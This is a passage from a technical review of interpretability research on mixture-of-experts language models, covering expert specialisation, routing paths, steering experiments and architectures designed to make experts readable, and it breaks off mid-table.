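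These are among the clearest cases, but at least a dozen of the 128 labels join themes with no obvious connection, including "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". The true number of mixed experts may be higher, because the language model had to keep each label to nine words and drop the weaker themes if they didn't all fit. The grouping step then placed each mixed expert by its main theme. The SAE failed to reproduce 25% of the variation in the output of layer 30, and the findings come from a single model.

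### Which disagreements remain

Much of the conflict comes from what each study measured.

| Study | Measurement | What experts appear to be |
|---|---|---|
| *OLMoE*, *Mixtral of Experts*, *OpenMoE* | How often the router selects each expert | Subject specialists, token specialists or neither |
| Herbst and colleagues | Texts with the largest outputs | Specialists in one narrow task |
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict selection | Bundles of unrelated themes |
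| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Average gate weight, mostly at the last token | A few generalists and many minor experts |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Overlap between the most-used experts | A reflection of how the model arranges its vectors |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Share of each output feature | Specialists in subfields, some of them mixed |

The expert that Zhuo and colleagues labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" could fit several of these descriptions. Its main tokens by gate weight are "the", "and" and "of", which make it look like a generalist. The features it dominates have two separate themes. One of these features is active only on the "<=" sign in a binary search, a link to algorithms that a list of tokens would not show. If all the expert's largest outputs came from texts about exercise, the method of Herbst and colleagues would label it a fitness expert, and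 the label would do well on similar texts.

A standing committee and a set of specialised experts can also exist in the same layer. Zhuo and colleagues count each feature once, however often it is active, so an expert that mainly handled the ends of questions might dominate few features and still receive most of the weight at those tokens. They found no expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B whose features overlapped widely with those of the others, so if the committee members are generalists, the features they dominate don't reflect it.

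It is still unclear how mixed a typical expert is. The experts that Zhuo and colleagues describe seem more coherent than those of Lasy and colleagues, but the two papers study different models and use different methods. One examines the features an expert writes, and the other examines the features that cause the router to choose it. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has 128 experts per layer, compared with 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each expert can be more specialised. Running both methods on one model would help to show whether the difference in coherence comes from the methods or the models.

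It is also unclear whether the themes within a bundle are unrelated. Lasy and colleagues suggest that an expert may group inputs that need similar processing, even if a person sees no connection between them. Some of Herbst and colleagues' labels describe operations, such as closing a bracket, more than subjects. If the themes within most experts share an operation of this kind, one sentence might be enough to describe each expert, but neither group tested this.

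When an expert's label lists several themes, someone tracing a single prediction can't tell from the label which one applied. The text often makes this clear, since a passage about squats is not about binary search, but then the label adds little. The per-token scores of Zhuo and colleagues are more informative because they show which features an expert contributed to at each token. However, they require a separate SAE for every layer, which Herbst and colleagues hoped to avoid by labelling whole experts.

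## Following a token's path through the experts

If an expert handles several unrelated themes, the other experts that processed the same token may show which theme applies. Suppose one expert handles injuries and computer code, and an expert in the next layer handles code and legal terms. A token that goes through both probably relates to code. The sequence of experts a token passes through across layers is its expert path. Ye and colleagues argue that single experts are polysemantic but paths are monosemantic, so researchers should interpret paths instead of experts.

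### How many paths there are

For each token, a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B runs one of 1.4 trillion possible sets of experts. Recording which set ran takes about 40 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Recording a token's full path through all 48 layers takes about 1,940 bits, and there are roughly 10⁵⁸³ possible paths.

Most studies record only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, which gives the top-1 path. Identifying one expert out of 128 takes 7 bits, so a top-1 path through 48 layers takes 336 bits, and there are about 10¹⁰¹ possible paths. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) uses top-1 paths because they give each token a single sequence of experts, which makes paths easy to count. But they leave out the other seven experts in each layer and all the gate weights. Based on the averages Zhuo and colleagues measured in layer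 30, those seven experts carry 77% of the gate weight.

Even top-1 paths rarely repeat. Gu and colleagues recorded them in a model with 24 layers of 16 experts, which allows about 10²⁹ paths. Their 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths, so at least 74% of the tokens took a path that no other token in the sample took. Under any router, 7 million tokens could take only a tiny fraction of 10²⁹ paths, so the small fraction that the researchers report doesn't show that tokens cluster. The frequent paths do look meaningful. Some mostly carry punctuation, and others carry personal names or verbs such as "said" and "explained".

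A model can also work with far fewer paths. Gu and colleagues trained a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router, paused after 1.25% of the training to find the most frequent paths, and allowed only those paths for the rest. The average score on eight tests was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100, and 48.9% with 500, about the same as the 48.7% without the restriction. People could label 500 paths one by one. However, each path would have to serve more kinds of tokens, and the researchers didn't check whether the 500 were readable. The model was also small, with 0.9 billion parameters.

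### What the router reads

Ye and colleagues explain why paths might carry meaning by splitting the residual stream into two parts. The control part is everything the router can read, and the content part is everything it can't. If R is the router's matrix, with one row per expert, then

h = h_control + h_content, where R · h_content = 0

If a router has two experts whose rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a token with the vector (2, −1, 5) has the control part (2, −1, 0) and the content part (0, 0, 5). The experts' scores are 2 and −1, and changing the 5 to 500 would not affect them. The chosen expert still receives all three numbers. In a real model the rows don't line up with the axes, so Ye and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions that the rows span.

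They split the residual stream this way in six models, using about 2 million tokens. They then trained probes on each part separately to predict the top-1 expert in the current layer and in the next one. The table gives the probes' approximate accuracy.

| Part of the residual stream | Expert in this layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 99% | 35% |
| Content | 67% | 65–75% |

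The 99% figure mainly confirms that the split is correct, since the control part determines the choice. Ye and colleagues consider the drop to 35% more important. They conclude that the control signal "rotates", meaning that each router sorts tokens by different information, and that the experts turn one layer's content into the next layer's control signal. Many rough choices, each made on a different basis, could then together describe the token precisely.

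The probes are weaker evidence for this than the wording suggests. The control part still holds a good deal of information about the next choice, since its 35% accuracy is far above chance, which is under 1% with 128 experts. The content part predicts the current expert 67% of the time even though it can't influence that choice, so a probe can succeed without finding a cause. Content would also predict the next expert well even if the experts left it unchanged, because the next router reads different directions, most of which belong to the current layer's content.

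Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, found that some of the rotation is only a change of coordinates. Two routers may use much the same information even though it lies along different directions, just as two maps of a town may have north at different edges. The researchers rotated each layer's control part to line up the same tokens as closely as possible across layers, then fitted one linear rule to predict each layer's control part from the one before. In OLMoE, the rule explained 5% of the variation before alignment and 49% after. Fitting a separate rule for every pair of layers raised this only to 55%. Across four models, the single rule did 79–90% as well as the separate ones.

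The expert choices along a path are therefore not independent. Gu and colleagues showed this more directly by matching each expert with its closest counterpart in the next layer. In their ordinary model, 62% of tokens went from an expert to its counterpart, compared with about 6% if the choices were unrelated. Each layer still adds new information, since even the separate rules in Labzin and colleagues' models left 21% to 51% of the variation unexplained.

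### Whether paths group tokens by meaning

In the best-known example, Ye and colleagues had language models write texts in which a colon marks a type in Python code, introduces a list, or separates hours from minutes. They then plotted the top-1 paths of 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the paths for the three uses formed visibly different bundles. The token is always the same, so the difference comes from its context.

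But a single layer, rather than a whole path, would usually be enough to tell these colons apart. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026), a later study of the same model, found that the three uses went to different experts in 26 of the 32 layers it examined. The path might still help to identify a use when the alternatives aren't known in advance, because one expert may receive clock times along with many unrelated things.

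To see which tokens share a path, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b. They grouped tokens that had the same top-1 expert in each of the nine middle layers from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for fats in the blood. A third contained brand names, including Adidas and the Chinese name of Lenovo. These groupings fit another of their findings, that in the middle layers most of the information about a token's language and identity is in the content part and little is in the control part.

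Ye and colleagues say that thousands of groups are similarly coherent, but don't report what share of all tokens these groups contain. Long paths also produce narrow groups almost automatically. Nine layers of 32 experts allow 35 trillion top-1 paths, so tokens sent to the same expert in all nine layers are likely to be very similar, whether or not the model uses the path as a unit.

A further test compares the two parts of the residual stream, although it doesn't use expert paths. In each of the nine layers, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters by their control part, and separately by their content part and by the whole vector. They grouped tokens that stayed together through all nine layers, took 100 groups of each kind, and had an automatic judge remove those with no clear meaning. Then they counted the distinct tokens in a sample of ten from each group:

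| Tokens grouped by | Distinct tokens out of ten |
|---|---|
| Control | 4.3 |
| Whole vector | 1.4 |
| Content | 1.1 |

Content groups mostly repeated the same token, while control groups brought together different tokens with a similar function. This is good evidence that the router ignores much of what distinguishes one word from another, but it doesn't show that control groups have clearer meanings, because at least 95% of the groups of every kind passed the judge. For someone reading a log, it may be more useful that tokens on the same path serve as examples of one another, even if nobody can say why they belong together. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect that finding the reason will be hard, because they think explaining expert use is at least as difficult as explaining the vectors the router receives.

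### Forcing tokens onto a path

All of this shows that paths go together with meaning, which leaves open whether the choice of path changes what the model does. Athmaram and colleagues tested this by making Qwen3-30B-A3B send tokens to experts that it would not have chosen:

1. Choose some tokens that express the target, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion.
2. Record the top-1 expert for each of them in every layer. The most common one in each layer becomes the target expert, and together these form the target path.
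3. While the model writes, add a fixed number, usually 8, to the target expert's score in layers 16 to 31. The router still picks the other seven experts itself.
4. Repeat with a random expert in each layer, as a control.

This changes which experts run and how much weight they get, but not the vector that the first altered layer receives.

In the format experiment, the researchers took colons that mark a type in Python code and forced them onto the path for clock times, steering a wider band of layers, from 8 to 39. The model would normally continue with something like "float" or "int", but with steering it wrote strings such as "188108824081". The share of digits in the text rose from 0.09 to 0.79, while a random path lowered it to 0.02. The path clearly affected the text, but it produced digits in general, and few of the published examples look like a time of day.

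Athmaram and colleagues designed the concept experiment to rule out simple repetition. They built the religion path from Chinese tokens and used it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as under a random path, and 12.4 times as probable on a second list of words that the researchers had kept aside. Their probability was also higher than under each of 30 different random paths, but the text itself barely changed.

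They suggest that formats show up in the text because they reinforce themselves, as when one digit makes the next more likely. In support of this, steering only the first token raised the share of digits to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60. Another, simpler reason the religion path had so little visible effect is that religion words had a total probability of only 0.8% per token even after the increase. At that rate, about 15% of 20-token continuations would contain one. The clock-time path, by contrast, could raise the probability of its target tokens to over 40%.

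Religion was also the most favourable case. Of the nine concepts, only religion and money responded strongly. Law responded weakly, and the other six didn't respond reliably. The path for nature raised the probability of religion words and lowered that of nature words. Athmaram and colleagues found that neither rare nor distinctive vocabulary explained the differences.

#### The inflated gate weight

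Adding 8 to an expert's score gets it selected and also gives it most of the gate weight. Athmaram and colleagues report that a top-1 expert normally has a gate weight of about 0.42, and that steering raised this to about 0.96. The other seven experts then share the remaining 0.04, so the layer behaves almost as if it had only one expert. The added weight affects the results. Adding 6 already made the target the top-1 expert in every steered layer, but increasing the addition to 8 still raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46.

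To separate the expert's effect from that of its weight, the researchers set the weight directly. They did this before the layer rescaled its weights to add up to 1, which raised the expert's weight above the nominal value. At a nominal weight of 0.42 (0.55 after rescaling), religion words were 3.45 times as likely as without steering, but the increase on the second word list was not statistically significant. At a nominal weight of 0.125 (0.27 after rescaling), the effect disappeared.

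The religion path's effect disappeared at a weight that may be close to normal. Zhuo and colleagues found that the top expert in layer 30 had an average gate weight of 0.23, well below the 0.42 that Athmaram and colleagues treat as typical. The two groups used different texts, which may explain the difference. If the lower figure better represents the steered layers, the religion path has an effect only when its experts get much more weight than usual.

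Which expert is used also seems to matter. A random expert given the same range of weights never raised religion words above their normal level. The religion path had a larger effect than paths made of experts that the router selects about as often, or whose outputs are about as large.

Other models responded less. For each, the table compares the probability of religion words under the religion path with that under a random path.

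| Model | Experts selected per layer | Religion words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 7.1 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 of 60 | 3.2 times |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.2 times |

At first, forcing the clock-time path in OLMoE didn't change the share of digits either. OLMoE doesn't rescale its gate weights to add up to 1, so steering more than doubled the total weight of the selected experts. When the researchers kept the total at its normal level, the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

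These experiments show that a path can push the output in a certain direction when researchers strongly impose it. To show that the model relies on the path in ordinary use, researchers would have to remove it and see the behaviour fail. Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally selected expert at a time and found no reliable difference from removing a comparable expert. They did not test removing a whole path.

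### One expert or the whole set

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied experts that the model had chosen for itself. Their method, activation patching, damages a prediction and then restores one component at a time to see which ones repair it. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", it works as follows:

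1. Measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer, "Virginia", to a wrong one, "Milan". The measure is the difference between their logits, the scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities.
2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the road. The preference shrinks.
3. In the noisy run, replace the combined output of one layer's experts at the last token with the output from the intact run. The amount of preference that returns is the layer's rescue.
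4. Do the same for a single expert, by replacing only its part of the sum.

The study used 256 facts for each of two models, half to pick a layer and an expert and the other half to test them.

In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the selected layer was 44. Restoring it brought back 0.90 logits on average, and restoring expert 69 alone brought back 0.46, or 51% of that. The other active experts restored much less on average. Expert 69 also restored more than the expert closest to it in gate weight, even when the researchers scaled both contributions to the same size. But noise had reduced the preference for the right answer by about 5.7 logits, so expert 69 restored only about 8% of the loss and never made the right answer the model's first choice.

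In Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two experts per layer, Lu and colleagues selected expert 6 in layer 19. That expert restored less than the other active one. Restoring both brought back the layer's whole effect, but this is almost guaranteed when a layer runs only two experts, so they also compared the pair with other pairs. It restored much more than random pairs did, but many of those included experts that were not active in either run and so had nothing to restore. A fairer comparison used the 70 facts for which noise had changed which experts were selected, and drew the alternative pairs only from experts active in at least one of the runs. The original pair restored 0.18 logits more than the average alternative.

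A recalled fact may depend heavily on one expert in one model and on a combination in another, so tracing a prediction along a top-1 path might miss the expert that matters, or one of two experts that work together. The two models differ in size, training and design, so comparing them can't show why they depend on experts differently.

The Qwen3 result also shows how little a path may reveal about a particular answer. The router selected expert 69 for 116 of the 128 test facts, whether they were about citizenship, geography or someone's workplace, so its presence on the path is almost no help in identifying which fact the model was recalling. The expert's output, however, was specific to the fact. When Lu and colleagues inserted its output from a different fact, the rescue fell from 0.46 to −0.03, even though a log of the path would contain the same entry in both cases.

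### When the output changes and the path does not

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an expert's influence comes from changing which experts later routers choose. They replaced one active expert with an inactive one in two or three chosen layers and recorded how the scores of the answer options on multiple-choice questions changed. A replacement can affect the answer both by passing different numbers to later layers and by causing later routers to choose different experts.

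When Xu and colleagues kept the later experts fixed after the replacement, the average change in the answer scores was still 91% of its normal size in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 93% in Gemma 4 26B A4B. Later switches still matter in individual cases because they cause sudden jumps. A method that predicts the change from smooth trends was almost exact when the later experts were fixed, but much less accurate when they could switch.

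Different paths can also lead to the same output. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the experts that the router chose with 32 other sets of the same size, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They changed one layer at a time and used correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 79% of tokens were "confident", meaning that the alternative sets gave the next token of the solution an average probability above 90%. For those tokens, the router's set gave a probability of 99.6% and the best set gave 99.8%. It would be misleading to say that the model produced such a token because of the eight experts the router chose, since many other sets would have done just as well.

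The choice of experts mattered more for the 7% of tokens that were hardest to predict. With the router's set of experts, the model gave the right token a probability of 40%, and with the best set it gave 61%. Part of this gap comes from hindsight, because the researchers picked the best of 33 sets after seeing the right token. Still, the router's set was the best for only 0.8% of these tokens, less than the 3% expected by chance. The path of such a token may show a poor choice of experts, which is useful to know but does not explain the output.

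#### Why the router chose those experts

A token's path also doesn't show why the token went to those experts. Explaining that requires tracing attention too. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that 86% of the experts chosen for the token "bank" differ between text about a river and text about finance. The token is the same in both texts, so attention must have brought in the information that changed the route, but the path doesn't show which earlier words it came from. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), switching off a single attention head reduced the average gate probability of the top four experts by 54%.

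Developers could design the router to record what contributed to each choice of expert. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) gives each router a second input, a list of 128 numbers that is not passed to the experts. Every layer adds an update to this list, so the list is always the sum of the updates so far. If the list raises expert A's score 3 points above expert B's in layer 10, that margin splits exactly into one term per earlier layer, for instance 2 points from layer 3, 1.5 from layer 7, −0.5 from layer 9 and nothing from the others.

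They trained two small models with this design, each with about 1.4 billion parameters. The design added less than 1% to the computation and changed perplexity by no more than 0.2% on average. The routers used the list, since ignoring it changed the selected pair of experts in 88% of choices in one model and 70% in the other. Over 90% of the list's influence, measured by size, came from updates earlier than the most recent one, so looking only at the previous layer would miss most of it.

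The record is exact but partial, because the router also takes the ordinary residual stream as input, and the record doesn't capture that part of its decision. The updates also need not have a meaning that a person could name. Javat and Kazakov say that the record is not a complete causal explanation of routing. It also covers only the choice of experts, so a researcher still has to look inside a chosen expert to find out what it computed.

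## Language models with experts designed to be readable

Most of the experts discussed so far come from models built for efficiency, and researchers had to work out afterwards what each expert does. Several groups have instead changed the expert layer to make its parts readable from the start. Monet has far more experts than usual, and MoE-X has fewer active neurons inside each expert. A third design gives each expert a single neuron, and Mixture of Wide Experts lets each expert write to only one place in the residual stream. Each group measured readability in its own way, so their scores don't show which design is most readable.

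### Monet

If experts handle unrelated themes because there are too few of them, adding more should help. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave every layer 262,144 experts, about 2,000 times as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B has.

In their model with 1.4 billion parameters, each expert has 16 neurons, and storing all the experts separately would take about 17 billion weights per layer. Monet instead stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves. Any first half can combine with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Expert (i, j) computes

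Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to first half i, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to second half j, and σ is the square of ReLU. The halves need only about 34 million weights per layer. Since N experts need 2√N halves, four times as many experts take only twice as many parameters.

The router scores first and second halves separately and multiplies their gate weights. Suppose it gives first halves 5 and 9 the weights 0.6 and 0.4, and second halves 2 and 7 the weights 0.7 and 0.3. Expert (5, 2) then contributes with a weight of 0.42, (9, 2) with 0.28, (5, 7) with 0.18 and (9, 7) with 0.12. The 1.4-billion-parameter model makes eight such selections in parallel and adds the results.

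The experts are therefore not independent. All 512 experts that share a first half respond to the input in the same way, and within one selection the router can't choose (5, 2) and (9, 7) without also choosing (5, 7) and (9, 2). A second version of Monet, which instead divides each expert's neurons into a left and a right half, usually performed better.

Park and colleagues trained this second version and ordinary dense models on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives the models' average percentage scores on eight benchmarks, with zero and five worked examples in the prompt.

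| Parameters (dense / Monet) | No examples (dense / Monet) | Five examples (dense / Monet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 / 0.85 billion | 46.3 / 45.3 | 49.2 / 48.5 |
| 1.3 / 1.4 billion | 48.4 / 47.8 | 51.8 / 51.0 |
| 3.8 / 4.1 billion | 52.0 / 51.1 | 56.7 / 55.0 |

Monet scored slightly lower than the dense models every time, despite having 8–10% more parameters. Unlike other mixtures of experts, it doesn't save computation, because it computes every expert half for every token and then gives most of them a weight of zero. As a result, the 1.4-billion-parameter model needs about 8% more computation than the dense one. OLMoE, which uses 1.3 billion parameters per token, scored 50.2 with no examples in the prompt after the same number of training tokens, compared with Monet's 47.8, but it stores 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on different text.

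#### Removing a subject

Some of Monet's experts look very easy to interpret. One responds to US states and another to chemical formulas. The word fragment "Bay" activates one expert in place names such as "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian". But Park and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how accurate descriptions of the experts are in general. Their main evidence comes from removing experts.

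They divided MMLU into 14 domains and called an expert a specialist if its routing probability in one domain was at least twice as high as in any other. They then deleted all the specialists for one domain at a time. Accuracy in that domain fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points, ranging from 0.4 for the miscellaneous category to 5.5 for chemistry. Accuracy in the other domains usually changed by less than 1 point.

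The drops are small partly because the model's accuracy was low to begin with. It answered about 35% of MMLU questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. Some of the figures are also based on few questions. Engineering has only 145, so its drop of 4.1 points is about six answers.

Park and colleagues also silenced neurons associated with one domain in a dense model of similar size, and this lowered scores in other domains much more than it did in Monet. Silencing the history neurons lowered the biology score by 8.0 points, more than silencing the biology neurons did. The comparison is biased in Monet's favour, though, because they silenced about 6% of the dense model's neurons for each domain but only 2.2% of Monet's experts.

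The results were much stronger for programming languages. In a version of Monet trained on code, the researchers deleted the experts for one of six languages and measured the share of problems the model could solve within 100 attempts. Deleting the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 points for Python and by an average of 1.1 points for the other five languages. When given a Python function to complete, the altered model wrote shell commands for starting a web server. JavaScript was harder to remove. It had more than twice as many experts as any of the other five languages, but deleting them lowered its share by only 9.1 points.

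Deleting experts also reduced the model's toxic output. Park and colleagues removed the 4.1% of experts whose routing scores correlated most with toxicity. On a set of provocative prompts, the share that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 93% to 77%, with no loss on the benchmarks. Removing 14.4% of the experts lowered the share to 56% and benchmark scores by about 1 point.

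These experiments show that Monet stores some kinds of knowledge in separable groups of experts. They provide less evidence about tracing a single prediction, because each deletion removed tens of thousands of experts at once. Monet also reuses each routing decision for four layers to save computation. Each expert number therefore refers to four different sub-networks, and a label based on when the router selects that number is the same for all four.

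### MoE-X

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) treats a mixture-of-experts layer as one wide feed-forward layer in which the neurons of unselected experts are zero. The paper's chess models have eight experts with 2,048 neurons each and run two experts for each token, so at least 12,288 of the 16,384 neurons are zero each time.

MoE-X also makes the selected experts sparse, in two ways. The experts use ReLU, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. The router also favours experts that it expects to have few active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so it uses an estimate:

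expected active neurons = D · Φ(μ/s)

Here D is the number of neurons in the expert, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The router estimates μ and s, the mean and standard deviation of the neurons' input sums, from the token and from the average and spread of the expert's weights. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, the estimate is about 325 neurons (16%) if the mean is one standard deviation below zero, and 1,024 if the mean is zero. The estimates closely matched the real counts. Because training can adjust the weights behind these estimates, it also pushes frequently used experts to become sparser.

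#### Chess as a test

Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in written records of chess games. Because the board position is known at every point in a game, they could check whether the neurons in one layer represented facts about it, such as which piece is on a certain square. The coverage score is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each fact, averaged over all the facts. The reconstruction score measures how well the position can be recovered from the neurons together.

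| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (first version) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The models used the same number of parameters per token and had almost the same loss. But the standard mixture and MoE-X had four times as many neurons as the dense model, so there were more candidate neurons for the coverage score, as in the probing experiments of Herbst and colleagues. Width clearly matters, because in a preliminary experiment a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table.

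The standard mixture-of-experts model is a fairer comparison for MoE-X because it has the same number of neurons. Coverage was practically the same in both, but the reconstruction score rose from 0.734 to 0.840 with MoE-X. Almost all of that gain came from ReLU, which raised the score to 0.829 with ordinary routing, while the new router alone raised it only to 0.740.

A design that looks readable in its own paper may do badly on another group's test. Monet and SoLU, both meant to improve readability, scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts can't work independently because their gate weights depend on shared halves. Another possible reason is that the test scored individual neurons, while Park and colleagues claim that whole experts are readable.

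#### Results on language

Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of MoE-X on ordinary text and compared them with GPT-2-style dense models and standard mixture-of-experts models. The table shows perplexity on OpenWebText, one of four test sets.

| Size | Dense | Standard mixture | MoE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22.83 | 18.36 | 19.42 |
| Medium | 17.19 | 15.43 | 14.78 |

MoE-X beat the dense models but used more parameters per token (180 million against 124 million for the small models, and 555 million against 354 million for the medium ones). Compared with standard mixtures of the same size, the small MoE-X did worse on three of the four test sets and the medium one on two. This suggests that ReLU and the new router reduce accuracy only slightly at these sizes.

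To test readability, the researchers had a language model describe 1,000 random neurons and use each description to predict which new texts activated the neuron. Neurons in the small MoE-X did about as well as the features of an SAE trained on the small dense model, and those in the medium MoE-X did better. Replacing the dense model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction made the model much less accurate, raising its perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60. MoE-X avoids this reconstruction error because researchers can read the model's own neurons.

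### Experts with a single neuron

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* and a companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) reduced each expert to one neuron. Such an expert is called rank-1 because it reads the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along one. Schug's tiny experts have the same form, but these also have an activation function, SiLU.

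The router compresses each token's vector to 64 numbers. Each expert has a learned vector in the same space, and the router selects the experts whose vectors are closest in direction to the token's. The main models have eight layers with 1,024 experts each and use up to 12 expert outputs per token in each layer.

#### Reading the output vector

A rank-1 expert always writes along the same direction, so researchers can estimate its role without looking at any text. A language model ends with a matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying an expert's output vector by this matrix shows which tokens the expert directly promotes. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and one in a middle layer promotes European capitals.

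Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted most. About 15% of the experts were clear specialists, with all ten words in one category. Another 8% seemed to turn one kind of input into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% mostly handled very common words and formatting symbols. The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic. The companion paper nevertheless calls its experts "monosemantic by construction". Each expert does have only one output direction by construction, but a single direction can promote unrelated words.

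The method also shows only an expert's direct effect on the model's output. An expert in an early layer may influence that output mainly through later layers that use its results, and its list of promoted words would not show this.

#### Steering and suppression

To test the labels, the researchers moved tokens towards a chosen expert's point in the routing space. On prompts that suited a time-related expert, this raised the total probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49. Across 44 varied prompts, the probability rose for 98%, with a median increase of 321%. The probability of place words rose by a median of 56%. The increases were smaller for financial words (53%), legal words (19%) and words about social groups (3%).

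Moving a token towards one expert also changes its distance from every other expert in the layer, so these effects don't come from the target expert alone. Steering towards a second expert in the same layer can therefore weaken the effect of the first. In one test, steering towards a time expert alone raised time words by 567%, but adding a place expert from the same layer cut the increase to 41%. When the added expert was a number expert from another layer, the increase was 513%.

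Blocking a single expert is a cleaner test. Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking the place expert lowered that of place words by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect. The researchers explain that the router rarely selected those two experts on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert would seldom have run anyway. Rewriting the place expert's output vector gave stronger evidence. It made place words 46% less probable on relevant prompts and didn't change predictions on unrelated ones.

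An ordinary linear router also allowed this kind of steering, with an increase of up to 293% for place words, so geometric routing isn't necessary for it. The advantage of the geometric router is that researchers can compare experts by their positions without first running text through the model.

#### Does the routing layout affect accuracy?

In the companion experiments, Ternovtsii and Bilak compared five ways of organising the routing. For example, one selects 12 experts at once, while another selects four in each of three rounds and updates the token after each round. Perplexity stayed between 33.93 and 34.72 across 15 training runs, and they concluded that the way routing is organised hardly affects quality.

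The type and size of the router mattered somewhat more. A linear router reached 32.76, a geometric router with as many parameters reached 33.14, and a geometric router with fixed random expert positions reached 35.03. A model can therefore predict text almost as well without training the positions that determine where its tokens go. For someone tracing a prediction, this is a reason to test what the experts do rather than assume that the route has a meaning.

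The accuracy cost of the one-neuron experts depends heavily on the baseline:

| Model | Perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 mixture, best geometric layout | 33.93 | 7.4 hours |
| Dense, equal computation per token | 34.49 | 3.5 hours |
| Dense, equal total parameters | 29.36 | 3.9 hours |

The first dense model has only 12 neurons in each feed-forward layer, which no developer would choose. The second has 1,120 and does about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token, yet it trained in about half the time the mixture took on the same kind of chip. At this size, the rank-1 design clearly reduced accuracy and increased training time.

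### Mixture of Wide Experts

In a standard mixture of experts, the selected experts all write to the same coordinates (individual entries) of the residual stream, so their outputs mix. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert its own coordinate to prevent this.

Their final models have 19 layers and a residual stream of 768 entries, with one expert per entry. Each expert reads the whole stream, passes it through eight neurons and produces a single number. The router selects 38 experts, and the layer's output is

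yₑ = gₑ · uₑ(x) if expert e runs, and 0 if it doesn't

where gₑ is the gate weight and uₑ(x) is the expert's number. If experts 3 and 500 run, they change entries 3 and 500 and can't overwrite each other. But this separation holds only within one layer. Expert 3 in the next layer writes to entry 3 as well, and attention can mix the entries.

A small experiment with artificial data shows why routing alone may not make experts readable. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which the models had to infer from noisy bits. Standard and wide experts predicted equally well, and both routers sorted the examples by cause. But in the wide design, individual coordinates were more closely tied to a single cause, and silencing an expert's part of the output affected fewer causes.

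#### The language-model comparison

Mankash and colleagues trained two models of each kind on 10 billion tokens, half science and half computer code. They then measured how readable the coordinates were:

1. For each coordinate, find the token that activates it most in each of 1,024 new texts, and rank these examples.
2. Have a language model describe the coordinate from the top 20.
3. Have it rate, from 0 to 10, how well the description fits the next 20. Divide the average by 10 to get r.
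4. Rate the same 20 examples against another coordinate's description. Call this score q.
5. Calculate readability as (r − q) / (1 − q).

The correction matters because a vague description such as "computer code" would fit many coordinates. A score of 0 means a coordinate's own description does no better than another coordinate's, and a score of 1 means it fits perfectly. The researchers tested 100 coordinates in each of the 19 layers of one trained model of each kind.

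| | Dense | Wide experts | Standard mixture |
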